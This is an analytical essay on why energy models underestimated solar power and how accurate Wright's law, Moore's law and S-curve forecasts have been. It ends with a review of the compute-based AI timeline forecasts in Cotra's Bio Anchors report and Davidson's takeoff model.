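A cap on yearly growth can limit how much solar a model builds, however cheap solar gets. In a model that started with 40 gigawatts in 2010 and allowed capacity to grow by at most 20% a year, solar could have reached about 620 gigawatts by 2025. Actual growth averaged 33% a year, and capacity reached 2,800 gigawatts. If the model includes learning, so that costs fall as capacity grows, the cap also keeps costs high, because reaching 620 gigawatts takes only about four doublings. If each doubling cut costs by 20%, they would have fallen to 41% of their 2010 level under the cap, compared with 25% at the actual growth rate. Henze found that some models add cost penalties for fast-growing industries, which have a similar effect.

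The other common cap limited the share of electricity from renewables, and it was 30% in several of the models that Victoria and colleagues examined. Victoria cites Denmark as proof that a country can go well beyond 30%.

Such caps reflect real grid problems. As solar's share rises, more of its output arrives when the grid already has plenty, so each extra panel earns less and operators have to switch some off. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues note that this raises the cost of each useful unit of electricity, and that some of the highest cost projections in their sample were high because they included transmission and storage. Cutting emissions quickly can also mean scrapping fossil-fuel plants early and running into bottlenecks, so Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025) added a penalty on the speed of cuts to their model in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*.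 Solar growth also has to slow at some point. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current exponential rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

A fixed cap on solar's share is a poor approximation. A 30% limit implies that adding panels causes no difficulty until solar reaches 30%, and that no more can be added after that. A cost that rises gradually with solar's share would let cheaper panels or batteries push the share up. Some models do something similar. *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* presents one in which the limits change with the mix of power plants on the grid.

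### Early subsidies

Many models reduced climate policy to a single carbon price, which makes solar's early history hard to reproduce. Suppose solar electricity costs $300 per megawatt-hour, coal power costs $60, and coal emits a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Solar becomes cheaper than coal only if the carbon price exceeds $240 a tonne. At any lower price, a cost-minimising model includes no solar, so the first few doublings of solar capacity never happen and the cost never falls.

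Germany's guaranteed prices got panels built anyway. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* identifies two crucial reasons for solar's growth, which are support aimed specifically at solar and fast learning, meaning that costs fell quickly as more panels were built. The two are connected because much of what Germany paid for was this learning.

### Exogenous and endogenous technical change

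Whether a model can show this benefit depends on how it treats technical change. If technical change is exogenous, costs fall on a schedule that the modeller fixes in advance, whereas if it is endogenous, they fall in response to something in the model, usually deployment, as in Wright's law.

Coppens and colleagues surveyed 22 families of models in current use. In 13 of them, including the 2021 version of the IEA's World Energy Model, technical change was exogenous, meaning it was set outside the model. In another five, which the researchers call semi-endogenous, deployment lowered later costs, but the algorithm selected what to build without accounting for this benefit. Only four fully accounted for it.

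A model's recommendations depend on why it assumes costs fall. If costs fall by themselves, the cheapest plan is to wait, so early solar looks like a waste of money. If they fall because people buy, there is also a reason to buy early. To measure the difference, Coppens and colleagues fitted a simple model to 739 scenarios from 13 model families, once under each assumption. When they weighed the costs of cutting emissions against climate damage, the cost that society should accept today for cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide was $73 higher when buying lowered costs. Nearly all of the extra $73 was a subsidy for deploying clean technology, roughly the kind that Germany paid for solar.

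Endogenous learning does not guarantee a fast fall in costs, though. Coppens and colleagues found little evidence that costs fell systematically faster in one type of model than in the other. In the scenarios, the cost of cutting emissions fell by about 3% a year if the fall is attributed to time, or by 14% per doubling of cumulative cuts if it is attributed to learning. They cite historical learning rates of 32% for solar, 19% for wind and zero for nuclear power, but warn against comparing these directly with the 14%, which is an average across every way of cutting emissions.

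Models with a learning curve also differ in how much the cost of solar falls when the world builds much more of it, and the effect can be weak. Krey, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Looking under the hood*, compared three models with endogenous learning, using Brazil as the example. In REMIND, solar in 2030 cost about $400 per kilowatt less with climate policy than without it. The difference was about $180 in WITCH and very small in IMAGE.

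Research spending is a different source of progress, and only two of the 22 families represent it. Economic models of research usually assume that existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier. Under Wright's law, by contrast, each unit produced raises productivity by less than the one before. At a 20% learning rate, once a technology has become twice as productive, the next unit adds less than a quarter of what it would have added at the start. Coppens and colleagues point out that most of the research-based models therefore can't reproduce the learning curves of real technologies.

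### Why agreement between models proved little

If fifteen teams all give solar a small role, their agreement is weaker evidence when they share cost estimates. A modeller needs costs for dozens of technologies in many regions, and it is natural to take them from an existing study. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found that a 2021 paper on meeting the Paris Agreement took its European solar costs from an earlier work, which had used a 2015 report by the German institute Fraunhofer ISE. Modellers also calibrated IPCC scenarios to the IEA's, so errors in the *World Energy Outlook* could spread to models that looked independent.

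A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n equally accurate models is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifteen models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent models. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but at that correlation, adding more models would never raise the equivalent number above 2.

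Krey and colleagues compared the inputs of fifteen models and found them quite different, both for the starting year and for later years. Published cost estimates varied just as widely, so one bad source can't have misled every model's developers. Yet despite their wide range, the 2050 costs that Victoria and colleagues describe were almost all too high.

The IPCC's selection of scenarios may have made this worse. *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology* (Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2021) collected 1,550 scenarios, of which 1,360 came from the IPCC's reports. The other 190 had on average 4.5 times as much solar capacity in 2030 and 3.7 times as much in 2050. The IPCC scenarios also had higher capital costs. Using only general information about who produced a scenario and how, such as the type of model and publication, the researchers could sort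 scenarios into five groups by solar growth with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%.

A gap between two groups of scenarios doesn't show which group is wrong, and Jaxa-Rozen told pv magazine that these scenarios are not predictions. Outsiders can still check the scenarios' input costs if they are published, but Eker notes in *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty* that only 116 of the 1,550 scenarios came with explicit cost data. For the rest, outsiders could not easily check whether the starting price was out of date.

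The critics are not fully independent of one another either. Christian Breyer of LUT University co-wrote three of the critical papers: Victoria's, *Are we too pessimistic?*, and the summary of the audit of the IEA's Outlooks. Together they are weaker evidence than three papers with no shared author, but the case against the models is still strong because it rests largely on prices that anyone can look up.

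### Optimism about carbon capture, and newer inputs

The same models were probably too optimistic about some other technologies. *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* notes that the IPCC's fifth assessment report stressed bioenergy and carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and storing it underground) but did not single out solar as strategically important. Creutzig says modellers expected the costs of solar's rivals to fall further than they did, or failed to foresee that they would rise. According to climatechange.ie's *Wind and solar power are on track to exceed expectations again*, nuclear power and carbon capture have repeatedly fallen short of model projections.

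The evidence here is thinner than for solar. Bioenergy is especially hard to judge because the 50 to 90 exajoules in the earlier comparison are for 2050. The errors are also linked, because a scenario with a strict emissions limit has to meet it even if solar is capped at 30%. The remaining cuts must then come from elsewhere, often from carbon capture. Low projections for solar can therefore lead to high ones for carbon capture, even if the modellers were not especially enthusiastic about it.

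Modellers have since updated many of their inputs. In 2015 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory expected large solar plants to cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050. By 2024 it expected $700 and had cut its figures for wind by almost half, according to Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues. Revisions this large suggest that the early estimates were too high, though they don't prove that the new ones are right. Jaxa-Rozen also said in 2021 that the IPCC's scenarios had only fairly recently begun to model solar technology and grids in detail, and that this work was still under development.

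Projections of solar costs still vary widely. pv magazine's *Solar PV Capex could fall to $192/kW by 2050* (2026) describes a study by LUT University and Leibniz University Hannover that projects capital costs of €166 to €720 per kilowatt in 2050. The top of that range is higher than the average cost of large solar plants in 2023.

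## How accurate are forecasts made from Wright's law and growth curves?

A simpler way to forecast the cost of solar panels is to extend their past record. Wright's law requires only data on past costs and production. The generalised Moore's law requires only past costs, because it predicts cost from time alone. Neither law includes floor costs or growth caps, and each uses the same formula for aluminium, transistors and beer, so researchers can test it on many technologies at once.

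### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on records spanning 10 to 39 years. In their hindcasts, Wright's law performed slightly better than the generalised Moore's law. A third formula, from Goddard, makes cost depend on how much the industry produces in the current year, so all progress comes from economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright's law and Goddard's rule, and a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, which they dropped because its predictions were erratic.

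Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law differed in accuracy mainly at long horizons, where the difference was borderline statistically significant. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons. The formula combining it with Wright's law did worse at long horizons, probably because the extra parameter fitted noise. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

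For every formula, errors grew with the forecast horizon. The square root of the log error rose linearly, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. Using the generalised Moore's law and data up to 2009, the researchers forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error was therefore a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

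### Why the two laws give nearly the same forecast

Suppose cumulative production x grows at a steady rate r, and cost C falls at a steady rate μ:

x = x₀e^(rt) and C = C₀e^(−μt)

The first equation gives t = ln(x/x₀) ÷ r. Putting that into the second gives

C = C₀(x/x₀)^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law with an exponent w = μ/r. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the values of w they measured directly in their data nearly matched those they calculated from the two growth rates.

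*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports, for example, that solar module costs fall by 12.1% a year while cumulative production grows by 31.8% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, the same exponent the researchers got by fitting Wright's law directly, which implies a learning rate of 23%.

Ups and downs in production do little to distinguish the two laws. If costs fell faster in boom years and slower in slumps, that would favour Wright's law, but one bad year barely changes cumulative production. The yearly growth of primary aluminium production fluctuated by about 26 percentage points in these data, while the growth of cumulative production fluctuated by only 4.

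Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts also tested Wright's law using the actual production of later years, which a real forecaster would not know. Despite this advantage, Wright's law beat the generalised Moore's law only slightly, and the two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction. That small lead could easily disappear if forecasters also had to predict production.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

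Costs can fit Wright's law well for several reasons. Manufacturers may learn from experience or save money by producing at a larger scale. Lower costs may also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Or research elsewhere may lower costs year after year while production grows for unrelated reasons.

A fitted learning rate can overstate how much production itself lowers costs. In US milk production, performance improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by 0.7% a year. This gives an exponent of 2.6 and a learning rate of 83%, meaning that milk gets 83% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles. At 0.7% a year, that doubling would take a century, and a lot else would improve in that time, so the extra production is unlikely to explain the whole fall in cost.

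To separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, researchers need a case in which production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War provides one, because the US government's demand for military equipment depended on the war. Production also rose and then fell, so production, cumulative production and time did not all move together (INET Oxford, *INET Researcher Seminar*). *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

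Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, also found that wartime orders raised productivity in American aircraft plants. The gains came mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Demand can therefore lower costs, but the size of the effect may depend on how much it strains the factories' capacity.

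The split between experience and time matters most when growth changes. Suppose it were half and half for solar modules too, and the growth of cumulative production slowed from 32% to 16% a year. With the same exponential formulas as above, a module that costs 100 today would cost the following in ten years:

| Cause of the fall in cost | Yearly fall | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Production only (Wright's law) | 6% | 55 |
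| Half production, half time | 9% | 41 |
| Time only (generalised Moore's law) | 12% | 30 |

If the even split is right, a forecaster who relies on Wright's law will overestimate costs when production growth slows and underestimate them when it speeds up. The forecaster will also overestimate how much a subsidy for extra production lowers costs. However, nobody has shown that the wartime split applies to solar panels, and urgent military demand is unusual.

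### A formula for the size of the error

A single predicted cost is of little use without a range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is improving), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average yearly change.

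Shocks are permanent in the random-walk model, whereas forecasting from a trend line fitted to past data assumes they are temporary. Solar prices had risen for a few years before 2009, partly because materials had become expensive. Nagy and colleagues forecast from the trend line, so their projection began with a sharp drop back to that line. A random-walk forecast would have started from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

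If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which add up. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend, which moves the forecast further off every year. A forecaster must also estimate K, so the errors follow Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution when m is small.

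Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. This is likely because shocks persist, so one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. With θ, the parameter that measures this persistence, set to 0.63, the formula matched the errors well.

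That match is less impressive than it sounds, since Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit those errors. The persistence they measured in individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, a value the tests rejected. Still, adjusting one number did not guarantee that the formula would fit at nearly all of the 20 horizons, as it did.

For long horizons and long records, Lafond and colleagues give a convenient approximation of the squared error:

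K² × (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their cost had been falling by 10% a year, with K at 0.15, over 33 yearly changes. A 95% range for 2030, 17 years ahead, goes like this:

1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or $0.15 per watt.
2. The bracket is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8.
3. Persistence multiplies it by 1.63²/1.40, or 1.9, which gives 49.
4. The standard error is 0.15 × √49, or 1.05 in natural logarithms.
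5. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is a factor of e^2.06, or 7.8.

The range is therefore $0.02 to $1.17 per watt. Modules have about a 5% chance of costing at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, the same figure Farmer and Lafond got from their full formula.

If the record had five yearly changes instead of 33, the bracket would widen from 26 to 75, and most of the uncertainty would come from not knowing the trend.

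A range whose top is 60 times its bottom will usually contain the outcome, so its success is weak evidence that the forecasts are unbiased. The outcomes could all fall in the lower half of the range. Farmer and Lafond therefore also checked the direction of the errors. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this well.

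Lafond and colleagues applied the same approach to Wright's law for 51 technologies. They related each year's change in cost to that year's growth in cumulative production, and the errors were again consistent with the formula. When production grows at a steady rate, the formula is the same as for the random walk. If production then grows twice as fast as in the past, the part of the squared error that comes from the estimated trend quadruples, because any mistake in the learning rate applies to twice as many doublings.

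### Comparison with expert forecasts

The usual alternative is to ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took past expert cost forecasts for six energy technologies, produced forecasts from the same period with Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer. In forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower.

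But every method underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. The researchers suspect that policy and markets changed the whole energy sector, so progress was faster than earlier trends implied. If so, the errors largely share one cause. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the result covers one period and technologies whose costs are correlated.

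Experts underestimated progress in batteries too. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. The curve that best fit the forecasts had battery packs reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024. Experts were too optimistic about nuclear power. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. In both cases, experts put the cost too close to that of established technologies, as if they doubted that anything could end up so cheap or so expensive.

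Experts do better with questions about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which experts rated how complex a design was and how much customisation it needed. The researchers then converted the ratings into learning rates seen in similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. This method could help with new technologies, which have too short a record for either formula.

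### From one technology to the whole energy system

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used the probabilistic form of Wright's law to estimate the cost of a global switch to clean energy. They began with hindcasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, which had a short and volatile record, were less accurate.

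These hindcasts again used actual later production. A better test is a forecast published before the outcome. Way and colleagues mention one from 2010 that used Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020. It was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the climate-economy models at the time. Across 2,905 model projections for that decade, the average predicted fall in the cost of solar systems was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year.

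Way and colleagues then wrote three scenarios. In the fast one, solar, wind and batteries keep growing for about a decade at somewhat less than their historical rates, and fossil fuels are nearly gone by around 2050. The slow one reaches that point around 2070, and in the third, fossil fuels stay dominant. The researchers simulated many possible costs for each scenario and added them up.

The fast transition had roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper than no transition, before counting any climate damage. The expected saving was about $12 trillion with future costs discounted at 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%. At the 1.4% rate, a scenario built around nuclear power cost about $25 trillion more than no transition. The cost ranges for individual technologies are wide. In the fast scenario, solar electricity in 2050 costs anywhere from $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

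The main conclusion does not depend on production causing the fall in costs, because the generalised Moore's law gave qualitatively similar results. But it does depend on the scenarios, in which Way and colleagues chose how much of each technology the world would build. Their results therefore show what a fast transition would probably cost, but forecasting whether one will happen requires a method for predicting deployment.

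### Why the ceiling of a growth curve is hard to see

New technologies often spread along an S-curve, with growth that accelerates, peaks and then slows towards a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

y = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is deployment, L is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate and t₀ is the year when deployment reaches half the ceiling. Early on, y is almost exactly exponential, and an exponential contains no information about the ceiling. A curve with twice the ceiling and a later midpoint looks practically the same. The table compares two curves with equal early growth and ceilings of 100 and 200:

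| Deployment if the ceiling is 100 | Deployment in the same year if it is 200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 5% |
| 30 | 35 | 18% |
| 50 | 67 | 33% |
| 90 | 164 | 82% |

Ordinary noise in the data can hide a difference of 5%, so a forecaster at that stage can't tell which ceiling is right.

Estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling scatter unevenly around the true value. The yearly growth rate falls in a straight line as deployment rises, following k(1 − y/L), where k is the early growth rate, y is deployment and L is the ceiling. If early growth is 30% a year and the true ceiling is 100, growth should slow to 27% by the time deployment reaches 10. If a bad year makes it look like 24%, the implied ceiling is 50. If a good year makes it look like 30%, there is no implied ceiling. A forecaster who discards the fits without a ceiling as unrealistic keeps mostly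 those that are too low.

In simulations for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fitting methods tended to put the curve's ceiling too low, and that this bias could persist after 30% of the curve was visible. The estimates also varied a lot. A low ceiling makes the forecast flatten too soon. The IEA's solar projections had the same kind of error, although the IEA used a different method.

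Wagenvoort's correction relies on the estimates of growth and noise, which are roughly unbiased even when the estimate of the ceiling is biased. The forecaster uses them to simulate many artificial histories, fits a curve to each one and measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the known ones. The forecaster then raises the original ceiling estimate to compensate. For solar power and electric cars, the corrected curves pointed to continued growth.

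The correction assumes that growth follows a single S-curve, which is often false for technologies that depend on policy. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) shows that many countries have had several bursts of growth. A forecast may be too high if the curve is fitted during the first acceleration, before the slowdown appears in the data, and too low if it is fitted during a later pause that looks like the ceiling.

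### PROLONG

Jakhmola and colleagues developed a method called PROLONG, which uses countries that adopted wind or solar early to estimate how growth will continue elsewhere. It works in four steps:

1. A statistical test finds the year when a technology took off in each country, and the model ignores the erratic growth before it. Take-off typically came when solar reached about 1% of a country's electricity.
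2. The researchers simulate 13,000 imaginary worlds with 150 countries each. Every country has its own take-off year and grows along either one S-curve or two in succession.
3. A machine-learning model studies these worlds and learns how the early growth of countries relates to the later growth of the whole world.
4. The researchers feed in real national data, and the model returns a range of global growth paths.

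The imaginary worlds help because solar power has only one real history, and it isn't finished. These are PROLONG's central forecasts for 2023, made from data up to 2015, alongside those from two simpler methods. Errors are in doublings, as before.

| Method | Solar share of electricity | Error | Onshore wind share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.3% | | 7% | |
| PROLONG | 4.8% | −0.1 | 7.8% | +0.2 |
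| Exponential curve | 12% | +1.2 | 13% | +0.9 |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | −1.8 | 5% | −0.5 |

The simple curves missed in opposite directions, while PROLONG came close for both technologies. It also did better than the other methods on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. But the researchers designed PROLONG after seeing how wind and solar had grown, and for each technology they kept whichever version of the model performed best, so its real test will be how well it predicts growth after 2026. The researchers also say that industry forecasts based on actual projects are usually better for the next five years, and that PROLONG can't predict sudden breaks such as a geopolitical crisis.

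PROLONG's central forecast is that solar will supply 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and 21% in 2050. The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario for solar is above PROLONG's middle 50% range. The IEA underestimated solar for two decades, but if PROLONG's forecast is right, the agency may now be overestimating it.

Wagenvoort's thesis has a much higher central forecast for solar than PROLONG and a much lower one for wind. It fits 120 historical growth curves, finds that they tend to be lopsided, and uses their common shape to forecast renewables. Its central forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000. Its central forecast for wind is 5,000. If the world generated 60,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2050, roughly twice as much as now, PROLONG's 21% share for solar would be about 12,500, just below the bottom of the thesis's range.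 PROLONG's 26% share for onshore wind alone would be over 15,000.

Both methods are based on historical data, and their developers tested both with hindcasts. The forecasts still differ by a factor of six for solar and three for wind, and they differ on which of the two will be larger. PROLONG assumes that countries will settle into steady growth as the early adopters did, while the thesis allows solar to follow the path of history's most successful technologies. This choice affects the forecasts of deployment in 2050 more than the data do.

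### Technologies that did not improve

All the cost hindcasts favour technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil, gas pipelines and sugar. They used each technology's full record to decide which to remove, but a forecaster at the time, with five years of data, could not have known which technologies would go on to improve.

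A forecaster who applied a typical learning rate of 20% to nuclear power in the 1960s would have been far too optimistic, and the error would have grown as more plants were built. Nuclear power reached the market at about the same time as solar panels, and the cost of American nuclear electricity then rose by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond add that costs have tended to rise worldwide.

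Nuclear power is one of many exceptions. Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction has only offset the loss of easy deposits. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Wright's law works for a select group of technologies, so it isn't much help in forecasting a technology's costs until there is evidence that the technology belongs to that group.

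Many of the surviving records are for chemicals and come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They end just before the oil crisis of 1973 raised the price of the industry's main raw material, so the hindcasts did not test the formulas against that shock. The studies also overlap. Farmer co-wrote the papers by Nagy, Lafond and Way and co-supervised Wagenvoort's thesis. His three successful tests of the cost formulas used largely the same database, so they are not three independent confirmations.

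The rate at which a technology improves can change. *From Sputnik to Starship*, an analysis of space launch costs, finds a break in the trend around 2010, after which costs fell faster for each doubling of the payload sent to orbit. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have overestimated later costs. In the paper's central forecast, which extends the growth in payload since 2010, launch costs fall from $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040. That forecast would underestimate costs if the faster decline proved temporary.

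Forecasters must also decide whose production to count. According to *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, reasonable choices can lead to very different forecasts with the same learning rate. For example, total production of a new electrolyser design might grow from 1 unit to 16 while the whole industry's grows from 100 to 115. If the design's cost depends only on its own production, four doublings at a 20% learning rate cut it to 41% of its starting level. If it depends on the whole industry's production, it falls only to 96%.

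## What did the first compute-based forecasts of AI get wrong?

Human-level AI has never been sold, so forecasters had no past costs to extrapolate. The first detailed forecasts instead extrapolated the growth of computation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), now usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, which roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra presented the report as work in progress and not as her employer's official view. It gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

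In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judged the conclusion of Cotra's Bio Anchors report to be about twenty years too late. This judgment rests on newer forecasts, since AI that can do all cognitive work doesn't exist yet. The report's inputs are easier to check because Cotra had to predict spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress for the 2020s, and most of those years are now over.

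### Bio Anchors as a division

The forecast comes from dividing one distance by one speed:

years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The compute available is what the largest training run uses. In 2020 that was about 10²³ arithmetic operations, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The compute needed is a guess, and Cotra made several, which she called anchors. Most are based on how much computation a human brain performs and how much experience a model of that size would need to learn from. The amount of experience depends on whether the model must run for seconds, hours or years before it gets feedback on its performance. The most extreme anchor counts the computation done by every animal brain during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average and reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low, according to Epoch AI's visual guide to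 the report. The median was about 10³⁵ operations using the algorithms of 2020, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 used.

Growth has three parts. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, until it hit a ceiling at 1% of US output, or about $200 billion. After that it would grow by only 3% a year. Algorithmic progress would multiply the value of each operation by about 1.3 a year. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

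1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Five years of better algorithms make them worth 3.7 times as many, or 1.5 × 10²⁷.
2. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.3, or 2.4 a year, and reaches about 10³³ in 2040.
3. Spending hits its ceiling, and growth falls to a factor of 1.8 a year.
4. Effective compute passes 10³⁵ in 2048.

Cotra's own median was a few years later because she averaged over a very wide range of requirements.

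### What Davidson's takeoff model added

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Cotra, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* by Tom Davidson. It kept Cotra's range for the compute needed but replaced the single threshold in Bio Anchors with gradual automation of work. The model estimates how long takeoff lasts, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adopting the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

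Davidson's best guess is that going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make it five orders. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller number. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger might gain 120 points. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which would make it two orders.

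In the model, investors "wake up" when AI can automate about 6% of tasks, and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap.

AI also speeds up the research that improves it. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, researchers move to the remaining tasks, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit the total gain, which Davidson guesses cannot exceed a factor of 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half by a factor of 2 to 8.

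In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the four orders of magnitude take about 12 years with human investment alone and about five with AI helping. Across thousands of simulations with varied inputs, the median was three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors. Davidson attributes about six of those ten years to AI speeding up progress and two to faster growth in spending.

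The model has a structural quirk that is visible only in its code. A single curve sets the compute needed for every level of automation, and its shape depends on the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the compute needed for 5% automation falls to about a twelfth of what it was, and investors "wake up" about two and a half years sooner. There is no reason to expect early automation to become easier in the real world because the hardest tasks need more compute.

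Some reviewers thought Davidson's dates were too early. Kannegieter offered five separate arguments for later ones, and posted them at Davidson's encouragement.

### How far off were the growth rates?

Alexander credits both forecasters with coming close on spending and hardware prices. Cotra's figures for the early 2020s support this. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost perhaps $400 million to train. She expected a dollar to buy 32% more computation each year, and a later estimate is about 35%. Both forecasters ignored that training runs were getting longer, which added some growth in training compute. They were much further off on algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3x a year, while the later estimate is 3x.

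Alexander relied on an audit of Davidson's model that John Crox published in February 2025, using Epoch AI's measurements. Yet the two give different figures for the total:

| | Expected growth in effective compute | Later estimate | Years to cover 12 orders, expected | Years at the later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year | 22 | 12 |
| Crox | 2.5x a year | 12x a year | 30 | 11 |

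The later estimates barely differ. Alexander multiplies 3x for algorithms by 3.6x for the growth of physical computation, and Crox multiplies the same 3x by about 4x.

The expected rates are further apart, probably because Davidson's model has no single growth rate. Crox's 2.5x is the rate the interactive version assumes at the start. World output grows by 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19%, the share of chips used for the largest training run by 55%, and software efficiency by about 25%. These multiply to 2.4x, and slowly improving hardware adds a little. Davidson expected growth of about 5x a year for a while after investors wake up, so 3.6x could describe a period that includes both rates. But Alexander uses 3.6 both for the growth of physical computation that Epoch AI measured and for the growth of effective compute that the forecasters expected, so one of the two figures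 may be a mistake.

This affects how much of the error is attributed to algorithms. On a log scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in Alexander's figures and a little over half in Crox's. In Crox's version, physical computation in the model also grew only half as fast as it did in reality, so the praise for the spending forecast fits Cotra's forecast for the early 2020s better than Davidson's default settings.

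For the final date, though, the algorithmic error matters much more than the spending error. Rerunning the simplified Bio Anchors calculation with one input changed at a time gives these dates:

| Assumptions | Year in which effective compute reaches 10³⁵ |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2048 |
| Spending triples every year from 2025, up to the same ceiling | 2048 |
| Algorithmic progress of 3x a year | 2033 |
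| Both changes | 2031 |

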